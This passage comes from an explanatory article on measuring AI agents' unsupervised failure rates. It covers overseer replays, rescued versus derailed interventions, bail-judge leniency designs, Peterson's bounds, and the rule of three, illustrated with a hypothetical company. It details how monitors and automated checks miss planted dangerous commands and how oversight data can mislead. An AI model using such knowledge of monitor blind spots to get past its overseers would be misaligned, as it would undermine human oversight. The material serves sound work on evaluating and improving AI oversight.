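The agent's success rate depended heavily on where the continuation started. Among the 62 failures that remained, the agent succeeded in 3.5% of continuations from the first irreversible action and 27.7% of those from randomly chosen steps. The first figure is low partly because the researchers used it to select the runs. Many of the random steps also probably came before the agent's decisive mistake.

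### Noticing trouble and preventing failure

Canale and Soulis also used replay to test five AI models as live overseers. Each model watched 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. It saw every irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run.

| Overseer | Intervened in failing runs | Increase in success rate of failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs |
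|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The overseers intervened in almost every failing run but prevented fewer than half of the failures. If every intervention in a failing run counted as a catch, three of the overseers would have a catch rate c of 100%, and their correction factor 1/(1 − c) would be infinite. Counting only the failures that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash prevented gives it a correction factor of about 1.8.

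A model's skill at explaining failures afterwards also didn't reliably predict how well it could intervene during a live run. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could study a whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when it had to act live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards.

These results come from small AI agents in one simulated workplace, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis expect the method to work in other environments that engineers can restore, such as databases and virtual machines, but they have not yet shown this.

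### Rescued and derailed runs

Researchers can learn what interventions do overall by running the same tasks with and without an overseer. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox* to derive the rule quoted earlier for when intervention is worthwhile. Their overseer was a small AI model that predicted failures. In one version of the experiment, the overseer undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again.

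For the AI model Qwen-3-8B, they report 7 rescued tasks and 11 derailed ones in a set of 100 questions. The agent answered 58 correctly on its own, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Failed with overseer | Succeeded with overseer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed alone | 35 | 7 (rescued) | 42 |
| Succeeded alone | 11 (derailed) | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The rescue rate r is 7/42, or 17%, and the derailment rate d is 11/58, or 19%. By the rule, intervention would help only if the agent alone failed more than d/(r + d), or 53%, of the time. It failed 42% of the time, so the overseer made things worse.

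Some of the 18 changes may be due to chance. Taking the better of two completed runs for each question raised Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%, which suggests that about 11 in 100 questions can change from failure to success on a second attempt. A table based on one run of each kind has no control to separate chance from the overseer's effect.

The success rate of another model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to about 38% on the same questions, a drop too large to be due to chance. Repeated interventions often left the model with no steps in which to answer, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

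Vasudev and colleagues also give combined counts for two sets of tasks:

| Agent | Rescued, out of those that failed alone | Derailed, out of those that succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 58 of 234 (25%) | 13 of 89 (15%) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 66 of 387 (17%) | 31 of 142 (22%) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61 of 512 (12%) | 62 of 178 (35%) |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. For GLM-4.7, they imply that interventions caused 45 more successes than failures, yet its success rate did not rise on either set of tasks. Elsewhere the paper describes the rescue rates as rates per intervention, so the counts may not refer to tasks. The order of the three agents is more believable than the exact percentages, because MiniMax-M2.1 also had by far the largest drop in success rate.

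Derailed runs complicate the correction for the overseers' catch rate. If o is the observed failure rate, including failures that interventions caused, then

o = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d, so p = (o − d)/(1 − r − d).

Here p is the unsupervised failure rate. When d is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one, with r as the catch rate. When d is large, the observed failure rate can be higher than p, as it was for Qwen and MiniMax.

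When an agent is reliable, even a tiny derailment rate can distort the estimate of its unsupervised failures. Suppose the invented company's overseers prevent five in six failures but also derail 10 of the 9,856 runs that would have succeeded, about 0.1%. The log then contains 34 failures, 24 that the overseers didn't prevent and 10 that they caused. Dividing 34 by 1 − 5/6 gives 204 unsupervised failures, whereas the full formula gives the correct 144.

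### Counting helpful interventions

An intervention can help an agent without changing the outcome. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a small AI model that checks each action a coding agent proposes. It can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause to ask a person. On 50 programming tasks, one agent solved 15 alone and 22 with HiSentinel.

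The researchers rated 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful, but only nine tasks changed outcome, eight from failure to success and one from success to failure. An analyst who counted each beneficial intervention as an averted failure would get 109 averted failures in 50 tasks. Another overseer, which gave the same agent feedback every five steps, intervened 284 times and changed one task from failure to success and six from success to failure.

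Zhao and colleagues rated each intervention using the task, the proposed action and what had happened before it. They left out what happened next, because a lucky continuation could make bad advice look good. Averaging several replays would also reduce the role of luck, and it would measure the intervention's effect instead of relying on judgement.

Judgements can be wrong even with hindsight. To train HiSentinel, the researchers had GPT-5.5 look at recorded runs, including how they continued, and mark where an intervention would have helped. Human reviewers rejected 570 of the 2,252 interventions it proposed (25%). Common reasons were that the agent could have recovered from its mistake or was already correcting it.

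### Making a faithful copy

To replay a run, a company needs a snapshot of the environment from before the intervention, the same version of the agent, and a way to score the result. Standard logs of commands and decisions may not be enough to rebuild the environment, so the company has to save snapshots in advance. It should also run the replays soon, because AI providers sometimes change the models they offer online.

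Even the same model may make different decisions on the same input. Zhao and colleagues tried to save computing time by having HiSentinel reuse earlier calculations. This changed its decision in 13 of 896 cases with identical input. The agent also solved 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 22. Engineers should therefore also keep the technical set-up the same.

The copy may also cause failures, for instance if a password or network connection is missing. Suppose this ruins 5% of the company's replays that would otherwise succeed. The estimated number of averted failures then rises from 120 to 134, and the estimated failure rate from 1.44% to 1.58%. The company can detect the problem by also replaying some uninterrupted runs. If all the interventions came at minute 15, only 2 or 3 in 2,000 of these replays should fail after that point. If about 100 fail, the copy is faulty.

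### Other people, irreversible actions and delayed harm

If a coding agent asks the user a question during a replay, somebody has to answer it. In their tests, Zhao and colleagues used an AI model as a stand-in for the user. They gave it the full task description but told it to share only the information the agent asked for. A more generous stand-in could have prevented failures by volunteering facts that a busy user would have left out. The problem of standing in for people is worse when the agent deals with customers or when colleagues are changing the same code.

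Some actions are too dangerous to replay on a real system. If an overseer stopped the agent from deleting the production database, the company can let the agent continue only on a copy of the database, which may be expensive to make and may contain private data. For payments and email, the company needs imitation systems that accept the agent's requests without carrying them out. A replay can then show that the agent would have sent 500 customers the wrong price, but not how many of them would have complained or left.

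Harm can also appear after the replay ends. Waymo's simulations covered only the first impact, although a car can then hit something else. Schwall and colleagues consider this a small omission, because in police records of collisions between vehicles, 99% involved either a single impact or later impacts no worse than the first. A coding agent's mistakes can take much longer to surface. Its code may pass every test in the replay and then crash a month later, after the company has counted the run as a success.

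Replays also start from a codebase that overseers have kept in good order, so the replays miss any further failures that uncorrected mistakes would cause in later runs.

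## Can differences between overseers reveal the unsupervised rate?

Some overseers step in at the first sign of trouble, and others wait. If a company assigns runs to them at random, strict and relaxed overseers get equally risky work, so the company can compare how similar runs turn out with more and less intervention. Economists have used differences between judges in this way to estimate how defendants would have behaved if the courts had released them all.

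### Judges and the selective labels problem

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit a crime, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have done so. This is called the selective labels problem, because a human decision determines which outcomes (labels) appear in the data. A detained defendant corresponds to an interrupted run.

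*The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares judges with an algorithm that predicts misconduct. The algorithm may recommend releasing people whom the judge detained, and the data contain no outcomes for them. A technique called contraction avoids this problem by starting with the people released by the most lenient judge and using the algorithm only to choose which of them to detain.

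Suppose the most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and the researchers want to know how the algorithm would do if it released 80. They rank the 90 by the algorithm's predicted risk, treat the ten riskiest as detained, count the misconduct among the other 80, and compare the result with the record of a judge who released 80 of 100. They have all the outcomes they need, but the comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases, which random assignment ensures. The comparison also works better if the algorithm would have detained most of the ten people the lenient judge detained.

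Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the idea to New York City in 2018. They sorted judges into groups by leniency and started with the defendants whom the most lenient group had released. They then used an algorithm to choose additional defendants to detain until the release rate matched that of a stricter group. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices led to less misconduct than the stricter judges' choices.

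A company could use contraction to test a new automated check. Suppose a relaxed team interrupts 100 of its 10,000 runs, and 72 of the other 9,900 fail. The company ranks those 9,900 runs by the check's risk scores and treats the top 300 as interrupted too. If those 300 include 55 of the failures, the check would have missed the other 17, with 400 runs, or 4%, interrupted in total. The invented company's overseers also interrupted 4% of runs but missed 24 failures, so the check would be better at choosing which runs to stop.

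However, contraction can't give the unsupervised failure rate, which is the rate with no interventions. It can only show what would happen if overseers intervened more often than the most relaxed one did.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tried to estimate what the misconduct rate among defendants would be if judges detained nobody. They needed this rate to test whether New York judges treated white and Black defendants differently when their risk of misconduct was the same. If the court had randomly assigned cases to a "supremely lenient" judge who released nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been close to the rate they needed.

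No judge released every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the judges in their data, which covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance. For each judge, the researchers compared the release rate with the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were rearrested, adjusting for the courtroom and the time. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates, presumably because they also released riskier people. The researchers fitted lines and curves to these points and read off the misconduct rates at a release rate of 100%.

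| Estimate of misconduct risk | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants only | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| All defendants, straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| All defendants, quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| All defendants, local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| All defendants, bounds without extrapolation | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

(A local linear fit gives the most weight to nearby points, which here are the most lenient judges.)

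Arnold and colleagues tested the method on an average they already knew. They used court records to calculate a predicted risk for every defendant, including those detained, and then estimated the average predicted risk from the released defendants alone. The estimates were close, although the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the correct value. This is encouraging, but the test covers only risks that appear in the records, and judges may also respond to information the records don't contain.

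The estimates in the table have standard errors between 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points, but the choice of model can change an estimate by more than that. When Arnold and colleagues fitted a detailed model of how judges decide, allowing for differences in skill, the estimate for white defendants was 39.1%, 7 points higher than the one from the quadratic curve.

Even so, the correction was modest, because judges released 73% of defendants and misconduct was common among those released. The estimated risk for all white defendants was about 1.3 times the rate among the white defendants who were released. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) later used the same judges to correct predictive algorithms for the missing outcomes, and reports that this made the predictions more accurate.

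### What must be true of the overseers

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

This requires overseers to be assigned to runs independently of how risky the runs are. If senior engineers choose the most dangerous jobs and also interrupt the most runs, they will record more failures than they would on ordinary work. Strictness will then seem to prevent fewer failures than it does, and the extrapolated failure rate will be too low.

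Assignment is often random only within groups. The US Patent Office, for example, sorts applications by technology before they go to an examiner in the relevant specialist group (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025, *Leniency Designs*). Researchers therefore compare examiners within a group. The company should likewise compare overseers who work the same shift on the same kind of job. It can also check whether strict and relaxed overseers received jobs with similar recorded features. Arnold and colleagues ran this check on the judges they studied and found no significant differences.

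This method also assumes that overseers affect the outcome only through their interventions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that a patent examiner who also gave firms advice would violate this assumption. So would an overseer who rewrites vague instructions before a run starts. If strict overseers do this more often, the company will credit their interventions with preventing failures that their instructions prevented. Bail judges have fewer chances to affect the outcome in other ways, since they make one decision at a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes.

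The simplest extrapolation also assumes that all overseers rank runs in the same order and differ only in their threshold for stopping one. A strict overseer then stops every run that a relaxed one would stop, plus some others. Economists call this monotonicity. A weaker version, average monotonicity, requires only that, for any particular run, overseers who intervene more in general tend to be more likely to stop it.

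Even the weaker version can fail when overseers differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The most accurate judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of diligent people liable, or 59% overall. The least accurate finds 55% and 45% liable, or 51% overall. The most accurate judge therefore finds the most people liable overall but is the least likely to find a diligent person liable.

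Something similar could happen at the company. Suppose a skilled team interrupts 1% of runs and lets 0.72% fail, while a clumsy team interrupts 4% and lets 0.84% fail. A line through these two points gives a failure rate of 0.68% at zero interventions. That estimate must be wrong, because the unsupervised rate cannot be lower than the skilled team's 0.72%.

Statistical tests clearly rejected monotonicity for the New York judges. Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation does not require monotonicity, but it does require a curve of the right shape. They describe a simple model in which judges differ in skill and risk rises evenly from the safest defendant to the riskiest. In that model, a straight line is correct if average skill is the same at every level of leniency, and a quadratic curve is correct if average skill changes steadily with leniency. Risk is unlikely to rise so evenly across an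 agent's runs, because most runs are almost certain to succeed and a few are at high risk of failing.

### Three teams of overseers

Suppose the hypothetical company has three teams and randomly assigns 10,000 runs to each. The middle team has the same log as before, with 400 interruptions and 24 failures. To exclude chance differences, suppose exactly 144 of each team's runs would fail without supervision.

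| Team | Interrupted | Recorded failures | Averted failures (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 100 (1%) | 72 (0.72%) | 72 |
| Middle | 400 (4%) | 24 (0.24%) | 120 |
| Strict | 800 (8%) | 10 (0.10%) | 134 |

An analyst with only the strict and middle teams' logs would see the failure rate rise by 0.14 percentage points as the intervention rate falls from 8% to 4%, or 0.035 points for each point the intervention rate falls. Extending that line to zero interventions gives 0.24 + 4 × 0.035 = 0.38%. Between the middle and relaxed teams, the failure rate rises by 0.16 points for each point the intervention rate falls, and extending that line gives 0.72 + 0.16 = 0.88%. A quadratic curve through all three points gives 0.95%. All three estimates are below the true rate of 1.44%.

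The curve steepens near zero because overseers stop the most worrying runs first. If all three teams rank runs in the same order, their logs show how many of the runs in each part of the ranking would have failed:

| Runs, from most to least worrying | Would fail without supervision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 72 (hidden) | 72% |
| Next 300 | 48 | 16% |
| Next 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| Other 9,200 | 10 | 0.1% |

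The slope between two teams is the failure rate of the runs that only the stricter team would stop. For example, the middle team stops 300 runs that the relaxed team would leave alone, and 48 of those (16%) would fail. If we extend the line from the relaxed team to zero stops, we assume that the 100 runs even the relaxed team stops would also fail 16% of the time, when they would actually fail 72% of the time. All three teams stop those runs, so the logs don't record how often they would fail.

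The New York estimates were less exposed to this problem. Even a defendant with a 100% risk would have been less than three times as risky as the estimated average. The company's 100 most worrying runs, by contrast, are 50 times as likely to fail as the average run.

Researchers usually use leniency designs to estimate something else, the effect of a decision in cases where decision-makers disagree. The company could estimate this reliably. By comparing the relaxed and middle teams, it would find that each additional interruption prevents an average of 0.16 failures in the 300 runs on which the two teams disagree. The middle team's extra caution is therefore worthwhile in those runs if a failure is more than about six times as bad as an interruption.

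Comparing individual overseers instead of teams introduces another bias. Someone who has supervised only a few dozen runs may seem strict because several of those runs happened to go badly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that when there are many decision-makers, this noise brings back some of the bias that random assignment was supposed to remove. As a rule of thumb, the share that remains is about 1/F, or a fifth if F is 5, where the statistic F measures how well the assignment predicts the decision. The remedy is to leave out each run when measuring its overseer's strictness for that run, so that the run's difficulty doesn't affect the measure.

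### Bounds without extrapolation

The company can avoid choosing a curve by calculating Peterson's bounds for each team:

| Team | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.72% | 1.72% |
| Middle | 0.24% | 4.24% |
| Strict | 0.10% | 8.10% |

Because the company assigned the runs at random, the unsupervised rate is the same for all three teams and must lie within all three ranges. That leaves 0.72% to 1.72%, the relaxed team's range. This range is a quarter as wide as the middle team's, and it holds whether or not the teams rank runs in the same order. Similarly, Arnold and colleagues found that in New York, using more lenient judges, with a release rate of 90% instead of 80%, halved the width of the range for average risk.

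The comparison can also reveal a false assumption. If the strict team had recorded a failure rate of 2%, its lower bound would be above the relaxed team's upper bound. This could happen only by chance, or if the strict team had received riskier work or caused failures itself.

A mild assumption narrows the range further. Suppose the teams share a ranking, and the 100 runs that the relaxed team stopped were at least as likely to fail as the 300 that only the middle team would have stopped. Then at least 16 of the 100 would have failed, and the unsupervised rate is between 0.88% and 1.72%. The straight line through the two more relaxed teams therefore gives a useful lower bound but a poor estimate.

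Recent work on selective labels includes approaches with and without assumptions about the missing outcomes. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues, considers decision-makers who act on information missing from the data. It derives bounds on an algorithm's performance under various assumptions about how they selected cases.

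Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what can be learned from the data without any such restriction. They ask whether a regulator could replace an algorithm with one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. They can determine the full trade-off between accuracy and fairness only by assuming, as weighting does, that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing. Without that assumption, the data sometimes still show that a particular replacement would be better, whatever the missing outcomes were.

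The company could use the same reasoning to choose between two automated checks. Suppose it tests both on the relaxed team's log. Check A would have caught 50 of the 72 recorded failures, and check B would have caught 30. Both would also have stopped 90 of the 100 runs that the team interrupted, so the hidden outcomes of those 90 don't affect the comparison. In the worst case for A, only B would have stopped the other ten, and all ten would have failed. A would still catch ten more failures than B. So the company can tell that A catches more failures without knowing the unsupervised rate.

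Comparing overseers doesn't restore positivity for runs that all of them would stop. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that positivity is rarely reasonable to assume under selective labels, because humans never let through the cases that most obviously should be rejected. Hiring a fourth team would narrow the bounds only if that team would let some of the relaxed team's 100 interrupted runs continue.

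### Withholding interventions at random

The company can withhold some interventions at random instead of looking for a more relaxed overseer. The simplest way is to leave a random sample of runs unsupervised and count the failures. This gives the unsupervised rate for that kind of work directly, without a curve or a common ranking. But it is inefficient, since overseers would have left 96% of those runs alone anyway.

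A more efficient method is to have overseers watch every run and press a stop button as usual, while software randomly determines whether the button works. Suppose 300 of the middle team's 400 interruptions involve work in which errors are easy to undo, and the software lets a random third of those runs continue. If 25 of those 100 runs fail, the company can estimate that 75 of the 300 would have failed without interruption. Adding the 24 failures in runs that nobody tried to stop gives 99 failures in 10,000 runs. The drawback is that engineers have to repair the damage from 25 failures that overseers might have prevented.

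The other 100 interruptions involve dangerous work, where the company never withholds an intervention. Anywhere from none to all of those runs would have failed, so the unsupervised rate is between 0.99% and 1.99%. The experiment provides no evidence about how many of them would have failed, because overseers may use a different threshold for stopping dangerous work, and the agent may make different mistakes there. Assuming that the dangerous runs would also have failed 25% of the time gives a rate of 1.24%, but if 45 of them would have failed, the true rate is 1.44%.

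Once the software has overridden an overseer, it has to keep doing so for the rest of the run. If the overseer can step in again five minutes later, the company measures the effect of delaying intervention rather than removing supervision. Overseers probably still need an emergency stop in case an apparently harmless job becomes dangerous. The company should treat the outcome of any run stopped this way as unknown, which widens the range a little.

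The experiment can also change how overseers behave. If they know that the stop button often doesn't work, they may press it earlier or stop paying attention. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates a related problem with judges whose decisions depend on how many of their cases are in an experiment's treatment group. The same defendants were in the treatment group each time, and only their distribution among the judges changed. This changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about judges, but they are a reason to withhold only a small proportion of interventions and to spread those evenly among overseers.

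### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

A difference between two kinds of oversight is much harder to interpret without random assignment. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions manually with sessions in which the automated check reviewed them. All the sessions were from May and June 2026, before the check became the default, and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The company's safety systems had flagged every session for review. An AI model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

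A rating of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained harm at this level or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate was also lower with the automated check at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures count only flagged sessions, so neither is a failure rate for all sessions. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones, Anthropic's percentages would mean that 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones contained serious harm. The automated check would then have let through more harm, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic's article does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

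People who turned on the automated check before it became the default may also have been more experienced than other users, which would probably make the check look better than it is. Or they may have given the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would make it look worse.

The comparison also doesn't match Anthropic's experiment, in which testers missed 86.4% of planted commands and the check missed 11%. If those rates applied to real sessions, and dangerous actions were equally common under both kinds of oversight, serious harm would be about eight times as common with manual approval, but it was 2.6 times as common among the flagged sessions. The gap may exist because the planted commands and paid testers weren't typical of real use, but the way the safety systems chose sessions could also explain it.

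Anthropic could have learned more by first switching a random half of its users to the automated check and comparing harm across all sessions in both halves. Since the testers caught so few dangerous commands, users who approve actions manually may be the closest available equivalent of a judge who releases nearly everyone. If these users catch as few dangerous actions as the testers did, the harm rate in the manual half would need only a small correction to estimate the unsupervised rate.

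## How many supervised runs are needed?

More runs reduce random error but not the bias that interventions cause. The invented company recorded 24 failures in 10,000 runs, and another 10,000 runs by the same agent might produce 18 or 30. Dividing and multiplying a count of x failures by exp(1.96/√x) gives a rough 95% range. For 24 failures, that puts the observed failure rate between 0.16% and 0.36%. With a million runs and 2,400 failures, the range would narrow to between 0.23% and 0.25%, but the unsupervised rate would still be 1.44%.

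If the company knows that its overseers catch exactly five in six would-be failures, it can multiply the supervised failure rate and the bounds of its interval by six, which puts the unsupervised rate between 0.97% and 2.15%. Estimates that weight the uninterrupted runs can be much less certain, because a few runs with large weights may dominate the result.

### The rule of three

Some failures are so rare that the log contains none. Suppose the company's agent has never leaked customer data in its 10,000 runs. If the leak rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a leak is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

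(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 runs, the limit is 0.03%.

Under supervision, however, this is a limit on leaks that get past the overseers. If their catch rate is c, the rate of such leaks is p(1 − c), and the limit on the unsupervised rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(N(1 − c)).

N supervised runs without a failure therefore provide only as much evidence as N(1 − c) unsupervised ones. The table is based on the assumption that each catch rate also applies to leaks.

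| Overseers | Catch rate | 10,000 runs are equivalent to | Upper limit after 10,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| People like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 8,640 | 0.035% | 3,500 |
| The company's overseers | 83.3% | 1,667 | 0.18% | 18,000 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 1,100 | 0.27% | 27,000 |
| Near-perfect overseers | 99% | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |

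The interruptions can supply some of the missing evidence. If engineers could tell which of the 400 interruptions had stopped a leak, they would know about every would-be leak. If none had, the limit would be 0.03% at any catch rate.

A few recorded failures raise the upper limit quickly, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The company recorded two severe failures, and its overseers catch 93.75% of severe failures. Its best estimate of the unsupervised rate of severe failure is 0.32%, but the upper limit is 6.3/(10,000 × 0.0625), or 1.0%.

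### Uncertainty about the catch rate

A company that measures its catch rate with planted faults also has to allow for chance in that test. The correction factor is 1 divided by the share of faults that overseers miss, so its precision depends mainly on the number of misses. If the log contains x failures and overseers missed y planted faults, the relative standard error of the corrected failure rate is approximately

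s = √(1/x + c/y),

and dividing and multiplying the estimate by exp(1.96s) gives a 95% range. Suppose the company plants 60 faults and its overseers miss 10. With 24 recorded failures, s is 0.35 and the unsupervised rate is between 0.72% and 2.88%. If it plants 480 faults and they miss 80, the range is 0.92% to 2.25%, almost as narrow as if it knew the catch rate exactly.

The number of planted faults needed rises steeply with the catch rate. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that measuring the rate of a rare event to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. Here the events are missed faults. Adjusting the formula for misses that aren't rare gives 96c/(1 − c) planted faults, where c is the catch rate. That is 480 faults at a catch rate of 83.3%, about 780 at 89% and about 9,500 at 99%.

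Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands were therefore enough to measure its check's miss rate fairly well, at 11% with a 95% range of about 9.2% to 13%. To allow for chance in both the log and the test, an analyst can split the 5% risk of error evenly between them. This replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.7 and the 11% with 9.2%, which raises the limit after 10,000 clean runs from 0.27% to 0.40%.

If overseers catch every planted fault, the test gives no upper limit on the unsupervised rate. After 100 catches out of 100, the miss rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. But it could be 1%, which makes the correction factor 100, or 0.01%, which makes it 10,000. The company would have to use Peterson's upper bound instead.

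### Very low failure rates

For the most serious failures, even unsupervised testing can take too long. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate that low to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

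Safety drivers increase the required distance. In Waymo's Phoenix data, they prevented an estimated 59% of contacts. If they prevented the same share of deaths, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 670 million.

Aircraft software has even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

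Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the problem as a prediction. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. For the company, 10,000 supervised runs without a leak are equivalent to 1,667 unsupervised ones. If the company removed its overseers, the chance of no leaks in the next 10,000 runs would be 1,667/11,667, or about 14%.

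Many agents don't need to be as reliable as aircraft software, and companies can often test them faster. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of testing shrinks to 1.3 years. A company can similarly shorten testing by running many copies of a coding agent at once, but somebody has to check the results. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that once computers make very long tests feasible, confidence depends more on whether the test environment and the scoring can be trusted.

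### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company usually knows something about its agent before deployment, for example from earlier tests. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the log, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates. When failures are rare, the answer can depend heavily on the shape of that distribution, which few people could justify in detail.

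*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief. For example, a car maker might be 90% confident before road testing that its car's fatality rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. Many distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion.

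Suppose the maker wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If there have been no deaths, the least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car at the target rate has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or 2.1, which is just enough. The maker needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If it had started only 10% confident, it would need 476 million.

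The same method works for supervised runs. Suppose the invented company is 90% confident that its agent's unsupervised leak rate is at most 0.001%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. It would need about 750 unsupervised runs without a leak, or about 4,500 runs without a leak if they are supervised by its current overseers. Under the rule of three, it would need 3,000 unsupervised runs or 18,000 supervised ones.

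The saving depends entirely on the initial 90%, so the company needs good evidence for that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car maker could get this evidence from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. For an agent, a restriction that blocks access to customer data might serve the same purpose.

A single failure can reverse the advantage. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis that initially treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The least favourable distribution now puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the researchers consider physically possible. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so one death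 is strong evidence against the maker's initial belief.

### Updates to the agent

Developers often update an agent while collecting data about it, so the early runs may come from a different agent. Suppose the company released a new version after 5,000 runs, and 20 of the 24 failures came before the update and 4 after. The combined estimate is still 1.44%, but the estimate for the new version alone is 4 × 6/5,000, or 0.48%, with a range of about 0.18% to 1.3%. The new version's estimate also assumes that the overseers are as good at catching its failures as they were at catching the old version's.

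An update can also make an agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from an old version a developer can apply to a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the maker is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the maker is only 80% confident, the new version must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the maker had a strong belief about the old version's fatality rate, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse.

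### Rates that change over time

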